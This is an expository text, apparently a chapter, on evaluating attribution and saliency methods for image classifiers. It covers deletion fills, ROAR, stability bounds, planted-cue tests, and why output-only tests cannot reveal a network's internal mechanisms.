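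Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that occlusion, RISE and two gradient-based methods all give the optimal deletion order for a linear model when the fill is zero. They state that other methods, which rank pixels by weight alone, are optimal when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1. The second proof appears to have a sign reversed. Adding such noise to pixels with positive weights raises the score on average, so starting with the largest positive weights gives the worst deletion area. Their broader point, that the optimal order changes with the fill, still holds.

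They then tested the effect on real networks with eleven fills:

- zero, a random colour, the average colour of the dataset, its median colour, and the average colour of the image
- uniform noise and normally distributed noise
- pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- images with either the strengths or the positions of their spatial frequencies scrambled.

On ResNet50, the deletion ranking of more than 15 attribution methods changed so much with the fill that someone could pick a fill to favour a particular method. The insertion ranking changed much less. Picard and colleagues do not count this stability in insertion's favour, because 80% of the insertion score came from images out-of-distribution for the network, compared with 20% of the deletion score. They identified these images by comparing the network's activations for each image with those for the nearest training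 image. They also tried subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, a remedy from earlier work, but the ranking still depended on the fill.

None of the eleven fills both removed the evidence and kept the images close to the training data. Fills that removed more information moved the images further from that data. ResNet50 even assigned classes with high confidence to images that contained only the fill.

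Picard and colleagues therefore propose making a separate fill for each network. They search for an image that brings the activations in the layer before the output as close to zero as possible, so that the logits depend only on the constants in the final layer. To keep the image natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in the dataset and adjust only the phases, which determine where the light and dark bands fall. The resulting images look very different from one network to another. In their tests, this fill removed information more efficiently and stayed closer to the training data than the fixed fills.

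This is a sensible definition of "blank", but the search requires gradients and may not find the best image. The definition also constrains only the completely filled image, while most of a deletion curve comes from images that are part photograph and part fill.

Inpainting does not solve the problem for testing either. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, a faithful map ranks the snow first. When the snow is removed, an inpainter will probably fill the gap with more snow, so the network's husky score will stay high and the faithful map will get a poor deletion score. Picard and colleagues also show an inpainter reconstructing nearly the same picture from a random mask and a structured one, so that both masks received the same score.

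### A reversal in wafer inspection

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, show how much the fill can matter in an applied audit. They trained four networks to sort wafer maps, which record the faulty chips on a silicon disc, into nine classes. They explained ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, with attention rollout. This white-box method multiplies attention values across layers to estimate how much each patch feeds into the output. They explained the other three with Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients.

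| Network and method | Deletion area, zero fill | Deletion area, blur fill |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

With zeros, ViT-Tiny had by far the best score, and its lead held across three training runs. With blur, it fell to third and ResNet18 came first. Jia and colleagues defend zero as the natural choice because it stands for the background of a wafer map, whereas blur may leave part of a compact defect visible. That is a good argument for wafers, but it would not carry over to photographs, where zero is black.

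Under zero fill, the random-order control gave an area of 0.498 for ResNet18 and 0.508 for DenseNet121, so Grad-CAM was hardly better than chance on the first network and worse than chance on the second. Without this control, an area of 0.486 would have been hard to interpret.

RISE beat every other method in the table under zero fill, with areas between 0.091 and 0.130 on the four networks. This lead may come partly from the shared fill, since RISE also hides pixels by multiplying them towards zero, and Jia and colleagues did not repeat the RISE test with blur. Even with the shared fill, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products with and without defects, scoring 0.886 on ResNet18 against Grad-CAM's 0.413.

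A comparison of several methods should therefore include at least one fill that none of them used. If the ranking stays the same under two or three quite different fills, the choice of fill is unlikely to explain the ranking.

### Removing pixels and retraining the network

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". An investigator computes a map for every image, replaces the top-ranked share of pixels with a constant, and trains a new network on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels held information that the new network could not get elsewhere, and if accuracy stays high, they held no such information.

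Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data in which they knew which features were informative. When they ranked those features last, a retrained model lost no accuracy until 75% of the features had been removed and the informative ones started being removed too.

Later studies used ROAR on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that when integrated gradients or either of two other methods chose the pixels to remove, the retrained network kept its original accuracy until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, the fixed-area masks of Fong and colleagues, did much better.

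ROAR needs a great deal of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five removal levels with three repeats, or 120 training runs, and left out ImageNet for that reason. The more basic objection, raised in *GANMEX* (2020), is that ROAR tests retrained networks instead of the one being explained. The paper describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features. If the original classifier recognizes cows only by their ears, a correct map marks the ears. But a new network trained on cows without ears will learn to use muzzles, and its accuracy will stay high, so ROAR will give the correct map a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone.

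The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map outlines each cow perfectly, the new training images contain cow-shaped holes, and a network can learn to recognise the holes.

Smooth maps also have an advantage in ROAR. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, smoothing the maps from the paper's own method raised that method's ROAR result to match those of Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias linked to blurriness, both in ROAR and in ROAD, a successor that avoids retraining by filling removed pixels with values from their neighbours plus a little noise. One likely reason is that a smooth map removes whole patches, while a speckled map leaves neighbouring pixels from which a network can infer the missing ones. ROAR is now mainly of historical interest for judging one map of one classifier.

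### Directed prediction change

Other tests compare the predicted size of an effect with its actual size. To compute infidelity, an investigator adds random noise to the image, uses the map to predict the change in score, and averages the squared error of that prediction. The result varies between runs unless the investigator draws many samples.

*The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) offers a deterministic alternative. Like a deletion test, this method replaces features in ranked order and records the change in score at each step. It then adjusts the sign of that change based on whether the replacement raised or lowered the feature's value and whether the attribution was positive or negative.

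The sign matters for methods that describe small changes, such as gradients. A positive gradient for a pixel means that brightening the pixel would raise the score. If the fill brightens that pixel, the score rises as predicted, but the rise counts as a failure in an ordinary deletion test. The gradient describes a linear model's local behaviour exactly, yet in the researchers' experiments with linear models it scored only marginally better than random numbers on the ordinary measure.

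On skin-lesion images, the new measure used 40 runs of the network per explanation, compared with 640 for Infidelity. The average evaluation time fell from 4,925 to 594 seconds, an 8.3-fold speedup, and the median speedup was 9.9-fold. Most of the speedup comes from using fewer runs, so its size depends on how many samples Infidelity needs. Iselborn and colleagues chose 640 because the differences between methods were hard to see with fewer.

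They also report that the measure is less accurate on images than on tables. Each step replaces many pixels at once, and their directions may conflict. The replaced regions can also be out-of-distribution, so a deterministic result may be wrong in the same way every time. The ordinary measure is still appropriate for Shapley values, which compare the image with a baseline, and both measures can use the same network outputs.

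### Adding slight noise to the image

The third test asks whether the map changes when the image barely does. The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest value, over several slightly altered copies x′ of the image x, of

distance between the two maps / distance between x and x′

Suppose noise with a total length of 0.5 changes the cow's attributions from 0.35, 0.35 and 0.10 to 0.32, 0.38 and 0.10. The map has moved by √(0.03² + 0.03²), or about 0.0424, and dividing this by 0.5 gives a ratio of about 0.085. The investigator repeats this for perhaps 20 noisy copies and reports the largest ratio. Both maps must use the same regions and the same masks, or the estimate will include sampling noise. They must also use the same scale, because multiplying every attribution by ten multiplies the ratio by ten.

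The class score of each noisy copy should also be checked, because a faithful map should change if the score does. Klotz and colleagues add that the noise should be a kind that occurs in the images, such as speckle in radar pictures, since unusual noise creates out-of-distribution inputs.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, worked out how large the change can be. They proved that

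distance between maps ≤ g · h · distance between images

The factor g depends on how the method hides regions. For a fixed fill or marginal removal, g is the classifier's Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which its score can change as the image changes. For conditional removal, g is L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible score and M measures how quickly the likely hidden content changes with the visible content. The factor h depends on how the method combines the scores. For d regions, h is 2√d for Shapley values and single deletions, and √d for RISE.

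For real images this guarantee is usually too weak to use. With 50 regions, 2√d is about 14.1, which is also the maximum distance between two sets of Shapley values that lie between −1 and 1. The bound therefore rules nothing out unless L times the length of the noise is below 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every colour value of a 224 × 224 image has a length of about 3.9, so L would have to be below 0.26. Adversarial images suggest that ordinary networks are far less smooth than that. Lin and colleagues call their own bounds overly conservative in many cases.

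The theory implies that much of a map's instability comes from the classifier, so making the classifier smoother should make its maps steadier. Lin and colleagues confirmed this for Shapley values on handwritten digits, where networks trained with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had maps that changed less under noise.

A second theorem shows that if two networks give nearly the same score for every possible input, their maps must also be close. Conditional removal requires the networks to agree only on inputs that the data can produce. A grey fill also requires them to agree on images with grey holes, so a developer could alter the map by changing only how the network behaves on such images.

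Anyone who has the network's weights can apply the same reasoning by replacing them with random numbers, layer by layer, and computing the map again. A map that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the network learned. Lin and colleagues found that perturbation methods passed this check and that some gradient-based methods did worse.

Passing the noise test is only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. A map that marks the centre of every photograph, for example, would be perfectly stable. In the wafer audit, Grad-CAM on ResNet18 came close to this, putting nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes. Its average stability was 0.834, where 1 means identical maps, but its deletion area was about the same as that of a random deletion order.

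### Planting a cue in a known place

The fourth test creates a case in which the investigator knows the answer. It needs control over training:

1. Add a small coloured mark to most training images of one class, in a different position each time, and to no others.
2. Train one network on these images and another on the originals.
3. Add the mark to new images and remove it again. Keep the images in which this changes the first network's score substantially.
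4. Make the maps for those images and record the rank of the region that contains the mark.
5. Repeat step 4 with the second network, after confirming that the mark does not affect its score.

A good explainer ranks the mark near the top for the first network and low for the second. Varying the mark's position exposes explainers that always highlight the same part of the image, and the second network exposes those that highlight anything bright. With 50 equal regions, a random map would rank the mark among its top five in 10% of images, so the success rate should be well above 10%.

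Step 3 is essential because a network trained on marked images may still rely mainly on the animal. The test of explanatory inversion in the previous section rested on the unchecked assumption that the network ignored an added pixel.

This test can reveal errors that the other tests don't, including a stable map that leaves out the cue the classifier actually uses. It can also reveal a bad choice of fill, such as grey used to cover a grey mark. If either the mark or the animal is enough to produce the label, deleting one at a time will reveal neither, so some test images should contain the mark without the animal.

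An explainer that finds a compact mark may still miss texture, colour or evidence scattered across a scene. Iselborn and colleagues note that it is unclear how far results from synthetic data carry over to real data. The test also examines a specially trained network rather than the one in use. An investigator with only black-box access can make a collage of four photographs, only one of which shows a cow, and replace that photograph with another to confirm that it was the source of the cow score.

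### Why object outlines are not enough

Many studies compare maps with outlines people have drawn around the object. Two such measures are the pointing game and intersection over union, which divides the area the map and outline share by the total area they cover. Both measure how well the map locates the object, and they would measure faithfulness only if the network used the object and nothing else. A faithful map for the classifier that recognised wolves by snow would highlight the snow and so score badly.

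Klotz and colleagues describe two further failures. When a class fills the whole image, every highlighted pixel lies inside the outline, so even a random map gets a perfect score on some measures. When two things usually appear together, such as ships and the sea, the network may use one as evidence for the other, but evidence outside the outline counts as an error.

In Jia and colleagues' experiments on industrial products, ViT-Tiny's attention maps overlapped best with the outlines of the defects, at 0.244, but had the worst deletion area of the four paired methods, at 0.770. ResNet18's maps had an overlap of 0.133 and the best deletion area, 0.413. Deletion area depends on the fill, so these results do not prove that ResNet18's maps were more faithful, but overlap and deletion area clearly measure different properties. An outline becomes a useful reference once direct edits have confirmed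 that the model's score depends on the content inside it and hardly changes when the surroundings are edited.

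## What output changes cannot show about the network's inside

An explanation can pass every test of stability and faithfulness without showing how the network computes its score. For example, two networks can produce all eight scores in the cow picture's mask table through different computations.

### Two networks with the same eight scores

Both networks have two internal units, h₁ and h₂, and the same output formula:

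v = 0.1 + 0.7 (h₁ + h₂) + 0.1 G

In the ears-first network, the ear unit, h₁ = E, is on whenever the ears are visible. The muzzle unit, h₂ = M(1 − E), is a backup that is on only when the muzzle is visible and the ears are hidden. The muzzle-first network reverses these roles, with h₁ = M as the muzzle unit and h₂ = E(1 − M) as the backup ear unit. The table shows the units' values and the score when the grass is in view.

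| Visible parts of the head | Ears-first: ear unit | Ears-first: muzzle unit | Muzzle-first: ear unit | Muzzle-first: muzzle unit | Score, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| ears | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| muzzle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

In both networks, h₁ + h₂ equals E + M − EM, which is max(E, M) when E and M are each 0 or 1. Both networks therefore reproduce the original table, with or without the grass.

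No method that submits masked copies and reads the scores can tell these networks apart, because both return the same scores for every copy. Even a method that uses earlier scores to choose later queries, as ReX does, makes the same queries to both. With the same settings and random seed, occlusion, RISE, LIME, SHAP and ReX each produce the same map for both networks, even after querying all eight masks.

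Changing the fill doesn't distinguish the two networks either. If E and M are the outputs of an ear detector and a muzzle detector that both networks share, the two sums are equal for any values of E and M. The scores therefore match on every image, including blurred and inpainted ones. The derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels match too, so integrated gradients would also produce identical maps.

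An investigator who can change the units can tell the two networks apart with one experiment, which sets the ear unit to zero on the full image while holding the muzzle unit at its current value. The ears-first network's output drops from 0.9 to 0.2, because its ear unit was contributing the entire 0.7. The muzzle-first network's output stays at 0.9, because its ear unit was already at zero.

In the ears-first network, covering the ears in the photograph turns the ear unit off and the muzzle unit on, so the score stays at 0.9. Philosophers of causation call this pre-emption, in which one cause produces the effect while a backup that would otherwise have produced it stays inactive. Holding the muzzle unit fixed keeps the backup from taking over.

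### What follows from the example

The scores do not show how each network gets from pixels to output, including which unit supplied the 0.7. The shared map is still accurate about input and output. Covering the ears alone leaves both networks' scores at 0.9, and the Shapley values of 0.35 each for ears and muzzle correctly summarise both networks. Because the networks are constructed, they show only that the scores cannot rule out such internal differences, not how often trained classifiers have them.

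In the formal model behind ReX, Chockler and colleagues treat the whole classifier as a single internal node, so no variable could represent an idle backup. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on explaining networks through their internal causes, similarly argues that LIME alone reveals nothing meaningful about the causal structure between input and output, because comparing the input–output behaviour of two models requires only an input variable and an output variable.

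Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab illustrate the problem with a network that always adds three numbers correctly. Its behaviour is completely known, but this doesn't show whether it adds the first two numbers and then the third or uses another order. Testing a hypothesis about the order requires activation patching, which replaces internal values from one run with values from another.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a review of work on language systems, finds that many evaluations of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when their decisions are the same, so a correct description of the ears-first and muzzle-first routes would count as unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg do not defend the assumption,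 and they define a faithful explanation as one that reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which deals with models that explain visual decisions in words, explicitly rejects the inference from matching behavior to matching reasoning, since two models may give similar weight to the same inputs and still perform different operations on them.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is unproductive to keep refuting explanation methods with counterexamples, since every explanation simplifies and so must fail somewhere. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given use. The two cow networks are such a counterexample, so how much they matter in practice depends on what the user wants to do with the map.

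### When knowing the pixels is enough

A user who only wants to know which pixels matter can reply that how the network reaches its output is irrelevant. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) turn this reply into a requirement, called implementation invariance, that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs must have identical attributions. They argue that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, a definition that does not mention the implementation. Training from different starting points can also produce different parameters for the same function, and they see no reason for the explanation to change when only the parameters do. On this view, it is good that the two cow networks have the same map.

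Methods that read internal values can violate this requirement badly. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) gives an example in which a layer is added to VGG19, an image network. The contributions of two neurons in the layer cancel, so the network's outputs don't change. But one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the layers, then moves nearly all its attributions to regions disconnected from the output. Covering parts of the image with a grey square would have been a better way to find which pixels mattered.

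Output changes are enough for many uses. A doctor may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the predicted disease, and someone who disputes a decision may want to know whether the background changed it. Editing the image answers both questions, however the network reaches its prediction. Philosophers use the term functional understanding for knowing what a system does without knowing how it does it. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider methods that work on any model best suited to providing this understanding. However, Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) warn in *XAI Handbook* that a model can behave differently on perturbed copies than on real images, which misleads black-box explainers such as LIME and SHAP.

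Repairing a network by editing its parts requires more information than a map provides. Suppose that the ear unit also responds to deer, and an engineer wants to disable it. On the full cow picture, this edit would lower the ears-first network's output by 0.7 and leave the muzzle-first network's output unchanged. The engineer could not predict this difference from the maps, which are identical. If the engineer instead retrains the network with more pictures of deer, it matters much less whether the network uses the ears or the muzzle first.

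Perturbation maps also cannot show whether several errors have a common source in the network. A classifier might mistake deer, goats and dogs for cows, and the map for each error might highlight the ears. One faulty ear detector could cause all three errors, but so could three separate detectors. The maps show that the errors depend on the same part of the animal, which is a useful clue, but they do not identify the network components responsible. To find those, an engineer has to disable a suspected component and see which errors disappear.

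### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

The ears-first and muzzle-first networks give the same scores on every image, so knowing which route a network takes would not help predict its scores. Predicting scores on new images becomes difficult when networks give the same scores on the masked copies of one photograph but differ on other images. For example, if this cow's ears were brown, a network that recognised only brown ears would give the same eight scores, but it might fail on a white cow.

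Attributions are an unreliable guide even to the effect of small changes in the original image. Suppose a user must decide between two possible model behaviours, such as whether the score rises or falls as a feature increases. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, without further assumptions about the model, SHAP and integrated gradients cannot guarantee a better decision than random guessing. The proof covers methods whose attributions sum to the difference from the baseline and which treat each feature separately when the model has no interactions between features. It also assumes a family of models flexible enough to include many piecewise linear functions, a condition neural networks usually meet.

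This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. Increasing a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the score, and the score may still depend on a feature with zero attribution. For example, the three rules for the cow's head discussed earlier have the same Shapley values, but covering the ears lowers the score by 0, 0.35 or 0.7, depending on the rule.

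Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly and repeatedly about the behaviour of interest, which requires only black-box access. Their objection is therefore to compressing many scores into one number per feature. An investigator who already has the new images can run the classifier on them. Evidence from inside the network is more useful when nobody has the new inputs yet or there are too many to try.

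*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility on 270 small transformers that classified strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training strings equally well: equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or proper nesting. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of strings. On 1,000 strings where the two rules conflict, some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few instead used only the first symbol, a shortcut that had no visible effect on familiar strings.

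Models whose attention patterns tracked nesting on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings too. But when Li and colleagues disabled the components with these patterns, they found that some had been suppressing the rule. An internal signal can therefore predict behaviour without helping to produce it.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) identifies the causal mechanism behind a language model's correct answers on familiar inputs, then checks whether the same mechanism operates on a new input. Neither study involved image classifiers, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures of generalisation as a significant challenge for interpretability. It is reasonable to hope that a classifier's internals can predict its behaviour on photographs, but this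 has not yet been established.

### Cutting connections inside a classifier

Ahmad and colleagues intervene on the network's weights instead of the image. Their method needs full access to the network and a set of images from one class, and it works from the output backwards:

1. Start at the output for the chosen class. For each node in the last hidden layer, set the weight of its connection to that output to zero and leave all other weights unchanged.
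2. Run the images and subtract the original class output, before softmax, from the new one. This difference is the treatment effect, with one value per image.
3. Use a two-sided t-test at the 0.05 level to decide whether the average effect differs from zero. A significantly negative effect marks a critical node, because the class output falls without it. A significantly positive effect marks a harmful one.
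4. Move back one layer. For each node there, cut all its connections to the critical nodes at once and repeat the test.
5. Continue to the first layer. The critical nodes and their connections form the causal graph of the class.

In a convolutional layer, a node is a channel and its connections are filters. Testing every combination in a large network would be impossible, so the method follows only the connections that lead to critical nodes. It can distinguish networks that no mask can tell apart. For photographs that show both parts of the head, cutting the ear unit's connection has an effect of −0.7 in the ears-first network and 0 in the muzzle-first network.

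Among 500 nodes whose true average effect was zero, about 25 would pass the significance test at the 0.05 level by chance unless the investigator corrected for the number of tests. With enough images, even a tiny effect becomes statistically significant, so the size of the effect matters as well.

Ahmad and colleagues tested LeNet, a small early network, on MNIST digits. They used ResNet18, ResNet50V2, MobileNetV2 and the smallest ConvNeXt on ImageNet, and also fine-tuned these four on CIFAR-10. They built the graphs from one part of the validation images and evaluated the explanations on another. In an earlier version of their paper, they report eight relevant nodes for the digit 3 in LeNet's second convolutional layer, each responding to different parts of the digit.

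The researchers tested whether the graphs depended on cutting connections completely by running 1,000 experiments that only weakened them, multiplying the weights by random factors up to about 0.5. Between 98% and 100% of the nodes appeared in every run. Part of this agreement is automatic, because in the last layer the effect on the class output is exactly proportional to the reduction in the weight, and a t-test gives the same result when every value shrinks by the same factor. The agreement is more informative for earlier layers, but it does not show that a different set of images would give the same graph.

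To compare their method with others, Ahmad and colleagues turned the responses of critical nodes in the last convolutional layer into heat maps. These maps were clearly more stable under slight noise than those of the other methods, which included occlusion, RISE and several gradient-based methods but not LIME or KernelSHAP. This is probably partly because the graph stays fixed when the image changes.

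The method stood out less in tests of faithfulness. The researchers replaced the top-ranked superpixels with their mean colour and measured how far the class probability fell. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their method matched excitation backpropagation, a gradient-based method, and beat the rest. On ImageNet, all the methods performed similarly. This is unsurprising because the test measures how the output depends on the image, which perturbation methods measure directly. Looking inside the network did not produce a clearly better map of the pixels, so the extra access is worthwhile only if the graph itself is useful.

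The best evidence for the graphs comes from masking the critical neurons. When the researchers masked fewer than 20% of a class's critical neurons, starting with the most important, accuracy on that class fell sharply, especially in ResNet18 and MobileNetV2. Even masking half of them removed at most 3.8% of a network's neurons on average. The ImageNet evaluation covered only ten classes. Masking the same number of random neurons would show how much of the drop depends on which neurons are masked, and measuring accuracy on other classes would show whether the critical neurons matter specifically for that class.

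Ahmad and colleagues also masked small numbers of harmful neurons and report that this improved predictions without retraining. A pixel map cannot guide this sort of repair. The repaired network still needs to be checked on other classes, because a network can become more accurate on cows simply by predicting "cow" more often. The researchers intend the method for experts and say it does not extract concepts a layperson could interpret. They tested it on convolutional networks and leave transformers to future work.

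### A graph for a class and a route for an image

The causal graph describes a class, not the decision on one photograph. Suppose 90 of 100 cow pictures show both ears and muzzle, and the other 10 show only the muzzle. In the ears-first network, cutting the muzzle unit's connection changes nothing in the 90 pictures and lowers the output by 0.7 in the other 10. The average effect is −0.07, with a t-statistic of about −3.3, so the muzzle unit counts as critical for the class. Yet it contributed nothing to the decision on the 90 pictures that show ears.

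*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) raises the same problem for language models. Standard methods search for one circuit (a set of connected components) per task, which assumes that the model processes all examples of the task in the same way. The paper found that circuits from different variants of the same task could overlap little and explain one another's behaviour poorly. It proposes first grouping examples that the model processes similarly, then finding a circuit for each group. For the cow pictures, this would mean separating those with visible ears from those without.

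Even with access to a network's internals, more than one explanation may fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, the family that includes max(E, M), and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. It found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour and several algorithms that matched the cause-and-effect relations inside the same network. Setting the ear unit to zero can rule out the muzzle-first route for a given network, but more than one of the remaining accounts may predict the same drop to 0.2.
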